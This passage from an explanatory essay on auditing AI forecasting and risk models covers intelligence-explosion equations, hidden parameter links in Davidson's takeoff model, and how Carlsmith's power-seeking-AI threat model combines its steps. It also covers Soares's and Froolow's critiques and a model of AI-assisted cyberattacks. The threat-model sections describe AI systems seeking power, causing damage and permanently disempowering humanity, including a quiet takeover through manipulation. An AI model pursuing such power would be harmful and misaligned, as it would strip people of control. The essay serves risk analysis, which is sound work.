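where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 1,000, the usual formula and this one each give a million. Making the algorithms a thousand times better raises the usual figure to a billion, but the alternative stays at a million until the company gets more chips. An explosion in software would then do very little for capability.

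Cunningham and colleagues themselves avoid choosing a formula for research. They estimate how strongly progress currently feeds back into itself by multiplying three numbers:

- the growth of software relative to the growth of research effort, which they put at about 1
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which they have almost no direct evidence
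- the number of points gained as software improves, which is about 6.5 for each increase by a factor of e (2.7).

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1, which requires each point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, which is 9% per point over the 16 points gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

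Their conclusion that progress is still below the threshold depends heavily on how fast they assume algorithms improve. They assume that algorithms and research effort both triple every year. But they also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9%. Research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which would push the threshold back up. The method also measures the feedback at only one moment, so it can't show how long an acceleration would last.

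### What a single explosion date hides

The explosion equation gives one date for each set of parameters. Li and colleagues replaced the equation's smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies software efficiency by a fixed factor, and better software makes the next idea arrive sooner on average. They kept λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, with an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

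The smooth equation then reaches infinity after 16.65 months instead of the 19 calculated above, because growth accelerates during the first doubling, which takes only 3.94 months as a result. The choice between these two readings of "doubling time" moves the date by more than two months. Randomness has a much larger effect if ideas are big.

| Effect of each idea on software | Average time to explosion | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within a year |
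|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Almost none |
| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

All of this spread occurs even when every parameter is known exactly, so a Monte Carlo simulation of the smooth equation misses it. That hardly matters if progress comes from many small improvements, but if it depends on a few breakthroughs, the smooth equation gives far too narrow a range. Li and colleagues point out that the size of an idea has no direct counterpart in the data, so their table is an illustration, not a forecast.

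Randomness doesn't change the condition for an explosion in their model, which is still that r is above 1. But the smooth equation assumes that every improvement is used immediately, whereas a real company has to train and deploy a new AI first. Li and colleagues show that if AI researchers benefit from better software only after a fixed delay, however short, software never becomes infinite in finite time. Growth is still extremely fast, since with a three-month delay and the same λ and β, the total number of software doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

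Li and colleagues cite an estimate of r with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and the distribution they fitted to it gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases, the smooth equation gives a median wait of 17 months, but 15% of the waits are longer than five years and 7% are longer than ten. The average wait is infinite, because the wait grows without limit as r gets close to 1. Averaging the dates from a finite number of runs will still produce an ordinary-looking number, but that number will depend on how close the nearest draw came to 1, so the median is a better summary.

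## Checking for hidden links between parameters

Anyone who moves one slider at a time is assuming that the model's parameters are independent, which can be wrong in two ways. The code may link quantities that the user thinks of as separate, so that changing one also changes the other. Or the code may vary two quantities separately when they move together in the world, so that the model runs combinations that are very unlikely in reality.

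Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has examples of both. Its code is public, and a critic who read it closely found a result that looked like a mistake.

### The Full Takeoff Model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines takeoff as the period from when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can automate 100%. AI "can" automate a task if organisations could profitably make the switch within a year and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks.

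Two parameters matter most:

- The training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 100% of the tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms.
- The effective FLOP gap is that requirement divided by the requirement for 20% of the tasks. (FLOP stands for floating-point operations.) The best guess is 10^4, so AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 10^32 operations.

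At each time step, the model multiplies software quality, computation per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run. Effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can automate. Automation speeds up research and economic growth, which raises all three inputs in the next step.

There is also a trigger. When AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up". The share of the world's chips in the largest training run then starts to grow about threefold a year until it reaches a cap, and the people and equipment devoted to hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of about 4%. With Davidson's best guesses, AI can automate everything by 2044 after a takeoff of about five years. (According to AI Futures Project, newer data on compute and algorithms move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.)

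### The seventh root

The model needs a training requirement for every share of tasks, but the user enters only the gap and the requirement for 100% of tasks. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains that the code calculates the other requirements mechanically from the gap.

In the published code, "top" is the requirement for 100% and u is the seventh root of the gap. The table shows the formulas and their results for two settings. The code interpolates the shares between these points linearly on a logarithmic scale.

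| Share of tasks | Formula | Top 10^36, gap 10^4 | Top 10^39, gap 10^7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | top / u^4 | 5.2 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 20% | top / u^7 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | top / u^8.5 | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^30 |
| 5% | top / u^9.5 | 3.7 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^29 |
| 0% | top / u^10.5 | 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^28 |

The last column is for somebody who has changed their mind only about the hardest tasks, perhaps because they now think these tasks need a lot of reinforcement learning, which can take far more computation. DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as the language model GPT-1, though the two were about the same size. This user raises the top a thousandfold. That alone would also raise the 20% requirement a thousandfold, so they widen the gap by the same factor to keep that requirement at 10^32.

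The 5% requirement then falls to about a twelfth of its earlier value, although the user has learned nothing about easy tasks. The formula calculates the 5% requirement by dividing the 20% requirement by gap^(2.5/7), so if the 20% requirement is fixed, a wider gap above 20% always makes the tasks below 20% easier.

The 6% requirement falls about tenfold, from 4.9 × 10^30 to 5 × 10^29, and that sets off the trigger early. When the critic ran the model with these settings, AI could automate 6% of tasks about 2.5 years sooner. Making the hardest tasks harder had brought forward the investment boom. (A footnote in the copy of the report published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy puts the trigger at 3% instead of 6%. At 3% the requirement would fall about 17-fold.)

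The same thing can happen even if the user also raises the 20% requirement. Starting from the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI 2027 forecaster, the critic raised the top from 3 × 10^29 to 10^33 and the gap from 100 to 10^5. This raises the 20% requirement about threefold and the 100% requirement more than 3,000-fold. The 5% requirement still falls, from about 5.8 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^26, and investors wake up sooner.

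Davidson chose this curve partly for convenience, and the *Takeoff speeds report* openly discusses its shape. The formulas make the gap between roughly 1% and 20% half as wide as the gap between 20% and 100%, measured in factors of ten. Davidson's best guess is that the lower gap is at least as wide as the upper one. But under that assumption, many otherwise reasonable settings would imply that AI at the time could already do much more than 1% of the world's cognitive work. That work would have been worth over $500 billion a year, while estimates of AI revenue ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion.

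This is a sensible reason for the compromise. But a user who sees only two sliders cannot tell that there is a third quantity, the width of the lower gap, or that the code sets it to half the width of the upper gap.

The link also affects how to read Davidson's ranking of the parameters, which puts the training requirement first and the gap second. The ranking comes from changing one parameter at a time. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces the organization's website for the model, calls this a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. Changing the training requirement alone moves every threshold on the curve by the same factor. Its first place therefore reflects how hard tasks are in general, and is little evidence of the effect of the hardest ones.

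### Rewriting the curve

The critic then changed the code so that the thresholds below 20% are fixed fractions of the 20% requirement: 0.139 for 10% of tasks, 0.037 for 5% and 0.01 for 0%. The critic also made the 50% requirement a weighted average of the requirements for 20% and 100%. With Davidson's best guesses, the new curve matches the old one at every point in the table. The two differ only when the user changes the gap.

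The critic compared them in two scenarios. In the first, described above, the last tasks turn out to be a thousand times harder. In the second, AI that can do 20% of tasks still needs 10^32 operations, but an algorithmic trick then makes it capable of every task, so the gap is close to 1.

| | Davidson's curve | Critic's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harder final tasks: 6% automation | About 2.5 years earlier | Unchanged |
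| Harder final tasks: length of takeoff | About 8.6 years | 11 years |
| Clever trick: 6% automation | 3 years later | Unchanged |
| Clever trick: full automation | Just over 1 year earlier | 3.4 years earlier |
| Clever trick: length of takeoff | Just over 9 months | About 0.1 years longer |

The clever trick is the clearest example of the problem. If the gap is exactly 1, its seventh root is also 1, and every task from the easiest to the hardest needs 10^32 operations. Making the hardest tasks easier therefore makes the 5% requirement 27 times higher. This delays investors' wake-up by three years, which cancels most of the trick's benefit.

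The comparison for harder final tasks is less clear, because the critic's version also raises the middle of the curve, moving the 50% requirement from 10^35 in Davidson's version to about 5 × 10^36. That change could account for some of the difference between 8.6 and 11 years. Changing only the thresholds below 20% would show how much of the difference comes from them.

The critic also reports Davidson's reasonable defence of the link. If tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably more bunched together below 20% as well. The critic's curve doesn't allow for this, because it keeps the lower gap at two factors of ten whatever happens above it. Neither curve is clearly right, so it would be better to make the lower gap a separate parameter. The gap matters enough to justify this. When the critic widened it to match Davidson's stated best guess, the new version's date for full automation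 in the clever-trick story moved a little over two years earlier.

### Does a slower takeoff mean earlier AGI?

The opposite fault is varying parameters separately when the things they represent move together in the world. This is harder to find because it isn't visible in the code. It affects one of the conclusions Davidson drew in a post for people who may not accept the model itself, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023): "Holding AGI difficulty fixed, slower takeoff → earlier AGI timelines".

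A slower takeoff means a wider gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation. If the 100% requirement stays the same, the 20% requirement must be lower, so AI starts to speed up research sooner and AGI arrives sooner. Conversely, shortening takeoff by two years in the model delays full automation by about three years.

Some of that three-year delay may come from the seventh root. If the top of the gap stays fixed, narrowing the gap tenfold raises the 20% requirement tenfold but the 5% requirement 23-fold, so investors wake up later than you would expect from the change at 20% alone.

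The claim is hard to dispute as a statement about the effect of the gap. The critic objects to using it as a general rule about the world, because evidence for a slow takeoff is seldom evidence about the gap alone. The rule holds only if, for a fixed training requirement, the causes of slow takeoff are independent of the other causes of late AGI, and Davidson doesn't argue that they are.

Suppose takeoff is slow because companies find it hard to fit AI into their work beyond the easy 20%. The critic represents this with three changes to Davidson's best guesses, and leaves the training requirement alone:

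1. The gap widens from 10^4 to 10^7.
2. In research, AI's work on some tasks makes up less well for a shortage of people on the others. The substitution exponent ρ goes from −0.5 to −1.25.
3. Developers can no longer make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer, because costly integration leaves demand only for AIs that are cheap to run.

With these settings, takeoff is slower and AGI arrives later, which contradicts the rule. The change in ρ is large. Under the CES formula with unlimited AI labour, automating half of the tasks speeds up work 8-fold when ρ is −0.5 but only about 3.5-fold when ρ is −1.25.

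The third change may matter just as much, and it is the least convincing of the three. Davidson found that letting AIs think for longer shortened the best-guess timeline by about five years, so removing that option should lengthen it by about as much. But it isn't obvious that trouble fitting AI into ordinary companies would stop an AI developer from running its own systems for longer on its own research. Rerunning the example with only the first two changes would show how much the result depends on the third, though one plausible exception is enough to show that the rule isn't general.

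The critic credits Davidson's comments on a draft with improving the critique. Davidson's published argument for the rule is based on the effect of the gap, and he accepts that the mechanism can have exceptions. In a footnote to a related claim in Open Philanthropy's copy, he notes that AI might have big economic effects without being useful for AI research. In that case, a wide gap would bring little early help.

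It is also easy to overlook the condition "holding AGI difficulty fixed". The same post also concludes that takeoff is faster if AGI is easier to develop. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. So early AGI goes with a slow takeoff if difficulty is fixed, but with a fast one if difficulty varies. Someone who learns only that takeoff will be slow has reason to suspect that AGI is hard to develop, and may have to expect it later.

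An input can even depend on the model's own output. Davidson suggests that users who expect the economy to create new kinds of task should include those tasks in the training requirement. But the number of new tasks depends on how many years pass before AGI, which the model is supposed to calculate. The user would need a rough forecast of the AGI date to set the training requirement, and would then have to check that the model's date agreed with it.

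### Drawing linked parameters together

A Monte Carlo simulation can allow for links between parameters by drawing their values jointly, which is called correlated sampling. To see why this matters, suppose the gap is either two or six factors of ten and AI progress crosses it at either 1 or 0.5 factors of ten a year, with the two values in each pair equally likely.

| How the simulation draws the two | Possible takeoffs | Average | Chance of more than 10 years |
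|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2, 4, 6 or 12 years | 6 years | 25% |
| Wide gap always with slow progress | 2 or 12 years | 7 years | 50% |
| Wide gap always with fast progress | 4 or 6 years | 5 years | 0% |

Each parameter has the same range in all three rows, so a reader who checked only the ranges would miss the assumption that determines whether a takeoff of more than ten years is impossible or as likely as not.

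Davidson's main simulation, which has 10,000 runs, does include correlations. It strongly links the growth of investment in different areas of AI, and moderately links a high training requirement to a wide gap and a low training requirement to fast growth in investment. These correlations all tend to put the causes of a slow takeoff in the same runs, as in the second row of the table. Davidson later wrote that he had probably overestimated them, which makes extreme results too common. However, his parameters never go outside their conservative and aggressive values, which has the opposite effect.

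The simulation also links the parameters by redrawing some of them. If a draw implies that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the code keeps the training requirement but draws the other parameters again. This lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff from about five years to about four.

That check is a good idea, but it depends on the seventh root, because the code uses the same curve to estimate what AI can already do. Davidson illustrates the problem with a training requirement of 10^30 and a largest existing training run of 3 × 10^24. With those figures, the 1% rule allows a gap of up to about 3.8 factors of ten. If the lower gap were as wide as the upper one, which is closer to what Davidson believes, the limit would be about 2.8. The simulation would then have to reject more of the wide gaps, and takeoff would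 probably be faster.

### Links in two later models

Kwa draws the parameters of the eight-parameter model independently, which keeps the model simple but allows some odd combinations. One involves β, the rate at which software gets harder to improve. If staff and computing power had been growing for years at the rates METR gives for 2026, software efficiency would settle at a growth rate of about 15-fold a year with a β of 0.3, fivefold with a β of 0.5 and just over twofold with a β of 1. These figures assume that the other parameters are at the middle of their ranges and that automation gives no help.

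Kwa's starting rate is fivefold whatever the value of β. A β of 1 therefore implies that today's growth is unusually fast and will soon slow, while a β of 0.3 implies that it is unusually slow. Either could be true, since the inputs haven't grown at constant rates. But past growth is evidence about β, and drawing β independently ignores that evidence. A modeller could instead draw β together with the returns to labour and computing power, and keep the combinations that roughly reproduce past growth.

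The AI Futures Model specifies correlations between some parameters, such as those for how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. Other parameters make automation more powerful throughout the forecast, so they both bring the milestones forward and speed up takeoff.

As a result, short timelines and fast takeoff are strongly linked in the simulations. AI Futures Project looked at runs in which better taste alone would make each doubling of AI's effect on research take less than about 70% as long as the one before. These runs make up 17% of all simulations, but 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Part of that difference comes from a correlation the modellers built into the model, so the difference can't count as independent support for their belief that short timelines and fast takeoff go together. Rerunning the model without the correlation would show how much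 of the difference comes from the equations.

Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right. He suspects that if AGI takes a long time, a vast amount of computing power will have accumulated by then. The first methods to succeed will probably also use it inefficiently, which leaves a lot of room for rapid improvement. Late AGI would then come with an extremely fast takeoff.

Davidson's model contains an argument for the opposite. If AGI comes early, the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips, and developers can cross much of the gap by using more of them. He estimated that this share had room to grow by three to four orders of magnitude in 2023, but would have room for only one to two by 2030. The two arguments differ on whether developers will have more unused computing power to draw on early or late, and a single correlation has to represent their net effect.

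### Tracing what each slider moves

The check for links in the code takes an afternoon with most of these models:

1. Run the model and save every intermediate quantity, including thresholds and triggers that don't appear on the results page.
2. Change one parameter and run it again. If the parameter is a ratio, do this twice, once holding the top of the ratio fixed and once holding the bottom.
3. List everything that moved before the final result did.
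4. For each item, ask whether it would move in the world for the same reason.

The table applies this to three models. The row on Kwa's model assumes that AI can do 37.5% of research tasks at the start.

| Change | What else moves | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model: raise the 100% requirement a thousandfold | Every other requirement rises a thousandfold | Only if easy tasks are harder too |
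| Full Takeoff Model: also widen the gap to hold the 20% requirement | The 5% requirement falls about twelvefold | Only if tasks are more spread out at both ends |
| Kwa's model: raise 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 | The compute needed to automate half the tasks rises from about 2 to 8.5 times today's level | Yes, given the share of tasks AI can do today |
| AI 2027 timelines model: double the starting time horizon | The task length at which a doubling takes 4.5 months also doubles | No |

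The link in Kwa's model is harmless because it keeps the model consistent with its starting point. If automation responds more slowly to effective compute, AI needs more effective compute to get from today's automated share to one half.

To find real-world links between parameters, the modeller has to start outside the model. They can take the few parameters that affect the result most and, for each pair, try to name something that would change both, such as a shortage of chips or a slump in investment. If there is a plausible cause, they can run the simulation with the two parameters positively correlated, independent and negatively correlated. If the median or the tails differ a lot between the three cases, the correlation needs its own justification, as a growth rate would.

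## Checking how a threat model combines its steps

A threat model describes the steps by which AI could cause a catastrophe, sometimes with a probability for each step. Its result is usually a probability or an expected loss instead of a date. Using the wrong rule to combine the steps can distort that result as much as using a wrong number.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known example. It considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

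| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
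| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

The product matches the 5% that Carlsmith reports. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but the note includes no new figures for the premises. Changing either of the 40% premises to 78% would raise the product to 10%. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

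Multiplying the steps is valid because the probability that two things both happen always equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. But the answer can still be wrong if the forecaster doesn't properly account for the earlier steps when estimating later ones, or if the same catastrophe can happen without all six. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems, and describes his result as a lower bound because somebody might, for example, build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive.

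One extra parameter makes the second problem visible:

risk = product + (1 − product) × q

Here q is the chance of this kind of catastrophe if at least one premise is false. Using only the product of the six premises' probabilities assumes that q is zero. Carlsmith says he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises, which corresponds to a q of 1% or 2%. If q were 10%, the total would be about 15%, nearly three times the product.

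### Which outcome needs everything to go right?

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps tends to produce answers that are much too low. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain choose probabilities near 50%, so the product for n steps tends towards 1 in 2^n, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. He worries that Carlsmith's 5%, which lies between these figures, mostly reflects the number of steps.

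He also objects to assuming that catastrophe happens only if every step goes a particular way. One could equally list the steps needed for humanity to survive. The table shows how much this choice matters with six equally likely steps.

| Probability of each step | Risk if catastrophe needs all six | Risk if survival needs all six |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 98% |
| 70% | 12% | 88% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |

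A forecaster who gives every step a 70% chance would be fairly optimistic in the middle column and very pessimistic in the last one. A model is usually called conjunctive if the outcome needs every condition, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Carlsmith's model as an example of the first and a later essay by Soares as an example of the second.

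Rewording the premises doesn't change how they combine. Carlsmith's appendix gives a "positive" version of his argument, meant to correct for the way people respond to negative wording. In this version, APS systems won't be possible (35%), or else there won't be strong incentives to build them (20%), and so on, for a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. But any one of the six statements is enough for survival, so catastrophe still requires all six to be false.

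Soares offers an example of a survival story that really is conjunctive. Humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and is competent at it. At 50%, 75% and 60%, that gives a 22.5% chance of survival. (He says these are not his own numbers.)

Carlsmith replied that humanity doesn't strictly need all three. For instance, it might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a less competent research community might solve an easy version of the problem. His own first premise gives a stronger argument. If there is a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, humanity will very probably escape this particular catastrophe until then in at least 35% of cases, however hard the technical problem is, and that is already more than 22.5%.

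The example therefore also needs a term for survival when at least one condition fails. If humanity survives in 40% of those cases, its total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 53.5%. A product is exact only if the steps are together sufficient and necessary for the outcome. Carlsmith's premises are sufficient but not necessary, so their product underestimates the probability of catastrophe. The 22.5% would be a ceiling on the chance of survival only if Soares's conditions were necessary, and they probably aren't. Neither framing is neutral, because each leaves out some ways of reaching the outcome that it treats as requiring every step.

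Carlsmith also argued that some claims really are conjunctive. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you requires several unlikely events, and it would be silly to treat that as the default. The modeller has to judge how conjunctive an argument is. Carlsmith thought his own premises were close to what any story of this kind requires, and doubted that routes outside them made up anything close to half of the total risk. If they did make up half, the total would be about 10%.

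### How much of the gap comes from structure?

Soares put his own rough numbers into Carlsmith's six premises and got 69%. With a three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix, he got 77%. He took the difference as a sign that the extra steps had lowered his own estimate too.

Eight points is small compared with the gap between 69% and 5%, though. Both figures come from the same six-step chain, so the gap comes entirely from the probabilities assigned to its premises. Most of it comes from premises 3 and 5. Soares gives these 90% and 95%, while Carlsmith gives each 40%. Those two differences multiply the result by 5.3, out of a total factor of about 13.

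The dispute over premise 5 is about whether AI could do a trillion dollars of damage without going on to disempower everyone. Soares thinks this would require a very particular level of ability, so damage that serves as a warning will be rare. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to reflect a stronger link with premise 4.

Soares could answer that the structure influences which numbers people choose. Carlsmith's three-premise version was meant to test this, and it also gives about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%). But he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across versions, and admits that he was already used to thinking in six steps. A better test would give the two versions to separate groups of forecasters who had seen neither.

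### What proper conditioning looks like

Carlsmith and Soares agree that conditional probabilities can account for correlations between steps. If the first few steps of a story come true, something is probably driving the whole sequence, so the later steps should be given higher probabilities.

Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and governments and companies are equally likely to be careless or careful. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if they are careless and a 50% chance if they are careful. The average chance of each step is 70%, and multiplying six of those gives 12%. But the true risk is the average of 0.9^6 and 0.5^6, which is 27%.

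A forecaster can still get 27% by multiplying conditional probabilities. Each step that happens is evidence of carelessness, so the right probabilities are 70%, 76%, 81%, 84%, 87% and 88%. Few people would raise their estimates that steadily unless they had the hidden cause in mind, and Carlsmith lists this psychological difficulty among his cautions about multi-step arguments. In his exchange with Soares, he suggests making the common cause a premise of its own. In the example, that would mean first estimating how likely carelessness is, then working out the risk with and without it.

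### Froolow's race between outcomes

Another fixed choice in Carlsmith's model is to give every premise the same deadline, 2070, and ignore the order in which events happen. Froolow, the health-economics modeller who complained that analysts neglect structure, built a version in which the order matters. In that version, if researchers learn to make AI safe in 2050, this prevents an AI catastrophe that would otherwise have happened in 2055.

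His model has three competing outcomes:

- an unrelated catastrophe, which includes natural disasters, permanent totalitarian rule and people deliberately using AI to cause mass death
- a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, which follows Carlsmith's steps
- a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, that is good enough to remove the out-of-control risk completely.

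Each step has a probability and a length of time. Froolow took most of these from a 2022 survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He fixed the probabilities at their averages, so that changes in them couldn't affect the comparison, and drew the times at random from the survey answers. He also assumed that somebody invents advanced AI before 2070.

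Adding the race lowered the out-of-control risk from 9.8% to 6.7%, a fall of about a third. (Froolow mistakenly calls this a 30% increase at one point.) Not all of the fall is good news for humanity, because some of the risk moved to other disasters, which can now happen first.

The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median for alignment was 2060. A model that used only the medians would always put catastrophe first. To see why the full range of dates matters, suppose catastrophe is equally likely in 2040, 2055 or 2070, and alignment in 2045, 2060 or 2075.

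| | Alignment in 2045 | Alignment in 2060 | Alignment in 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in 2040 | Catastrophe first | Catastrophe first | Catastrophe first |
| Catastrophe in 2055 | Alignment first | Catastrophe first | Catastrophe first |
| Catastrophe in 2070 | Alignment first | Alignment first | Catastrophe first |

The medians are 2055 and 2060, yet alignment comes first in three of the nine pairs. (It is a coincidence that this matches the size of Froolow's result.)

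The table also depends on drawing the two dates independently. If fast AI progress brought both forward together, the only possible pairs would be catastrophe in 2040 with alignment in 2045, 2055 with 2060, and 2070 with 2075, so catastrophe would always come first. Froolow drew his times separately, so a run could combine one respondent's early date for alignment with another's late date for catastrophe. Drawing both dates from the same respondent would show how much of the fall depends on drawing them separately.

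Froolow may also have counted progress on alignment twice. Carlsmith already allowed for such progress when he gave premise 3 only a 40% chance, and he noted that 50 years is a long time to make it. Froolow tried to avoid the overlap by having the original step cover only the case where alignment is trivially easy, but his respondents may not have read the question that way. Their direct estimate of the out-of-control risk was 9.7%, almost the same as the result of the chain without a race. If that estimate already allowed for researchers solving alignment in time, adding the race lowers the risk a second time for the same possibility.

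Froolow concedes many limits. Money or expertise might hold up alignment more than time does, and alignment might come in stages instead of all at once. His model can't represent governments changing their funding in response to the danger. Some survey questions were ambiguous, and he is not an AI expert. He also says he forced dates into a type of model that handles them badly, to stay close to Carlsmith's. He claims only that his model suits questions in which timing matters, not that it is better overall.

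Even with those limits, the race model can estimate how the date advanced AI is invented affects risk. Moving that date from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the out-of-control risk, because researchers had longer to work on alignment. With Carlsmith's chain, the user would have to work out that effect first and then enter it through the six probabilities.

### Why varying the probabilities gave 1.6%

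In an earlier essay, *Dissolving AI Risk*, Froolow kept Carlsmith's structure and varied the probabilities instead. In each of 5,000 runs, he picked one survey answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. About half the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% of them gave a risk of at least 50%. His headline figure was 1.6%.

The lower headline came from summarising the runs with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results much more influence. The simple average of the same runs was about 9.6%, nearly the same as the fixed chain's 9.8%. When a simulation draws each step independently, the average product has to equal the product of the averages. The lower headline therefore does not show that uncertainty about the numbers matters much more than the race does.

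Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. A bet on catastrophe would win 10% of the time, which is the simple average, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 4.6%. Commenters objected that the geometric mean understates the chance of catastrophe in this way, and Froolow replied that he cared more about the spread than about any single summary. The spread is useful for deciding what to research, but 1.6% isn't the chance of catastrophe that his runs imply.

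Mixing answers from different people also lowered the result. When Froolow instead multiplied each respondent's own answers, the simple average was 17.3%. Missing answers make the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that people who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others. The model should keep this pattern if it comes from a real common factor, such as how careless companies are, but mixing the answers could be reasonable if the pattern only reflects people's temperaments.

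The other main objection was that all 5,000 runs use the same conjunctive chain. One commenter expected the same survey method to give a much higher risk with a disjunctive model, and suggested running several models and weighting them. Froolow agreed that structure needed its own treatment, and attempted this with the race. His only structural check in the earlier essay merged some steps to leave four. This made very low results less common but barely changed the headline result, and catastrophe still required all four steps to happen.

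### An adjustable version with outside priors

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model in Analytica, a visual modelling program. Users can enter their own probabilities for the steps. The model also separates uncertainty about what will happen from disagreement between experts over how likely it is. This improves on multiplying the steps into a single probability, because an average of 47% could mean that everyone is unsure or that half the experts say 15% and the other half say almost 80%.

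Users can weight the result of the model's six steps against outside priors, which are estimates based on general considerations such as how often detailed predictions about the future turn out wrong. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended weighting the two equally, which would give the outside priors more weight than the default did. One of their reasons was that investors in financial markets didn't seem to expect transformative AI soon.

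Suppose the six steps give 10%, the outside prior is 1%, and the user takes a weighted average. Equal weights give 5.5%, while a weight of three to one in favour of the steps gives 7.75%. Changing the weights lets the user adjust how much to trust the structure. But an outside prior has no steps, so it's hard to know how much new evidence about alignment, for example, should change it.

Averaging Carlsmith's six probabilities with a sceptical prior also risks counting some of the same scepticism twice. He says he tried, roughly, to include outside doubts in those probabilities. He had a general sense that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

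The workshop participants also questioned the steps themselves. A trillion dollars of damage makes sense as a stage in an open conflict, but not in a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. Several wanted to split premise 3 into the chance that somebody builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. Premise 3 can be true while some companies have aligned systems, which might help defend against the misaligned ones. The single probability for premise 4 then has to average over worlds with and without such defenders, which obscures the difference between them. The participants thought Carlsmith's chain leaned towards optimism, but they wanted to balance it with a chain in which survival requires several things to go right, rather than replace it.

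### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

More recent threat models use the same methods for smaller and better-documented harms. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack for the research group SaferAI, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same basic equation:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

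Each factor in the threat model has one estimate for a world without useful AI and another for attackers who have AI of a given ability. Two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, measure that ability by the hardest task an AI can complete.

The chance of success is itself calculated as a chain of steps. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The modellers include only the tactics an attack requires, and an attacker has to succeed at all of them. Within a tactic, the modellers can combine techniques using one of three rules. The table shows the result of each rule for two techniques that each have a 50% chance of success.

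| Rule | Meaning | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both | 25% |
| OR | The attacker can try both and needs only one | 75% |
| CHOICE | The attacker can try only one | 50% |

The choice of rule can change the result by as much as a factor of three. The OR figure also assumes that the techniques fail independently. If the same security software blocks both, trying the second leaves the chance at 50%.

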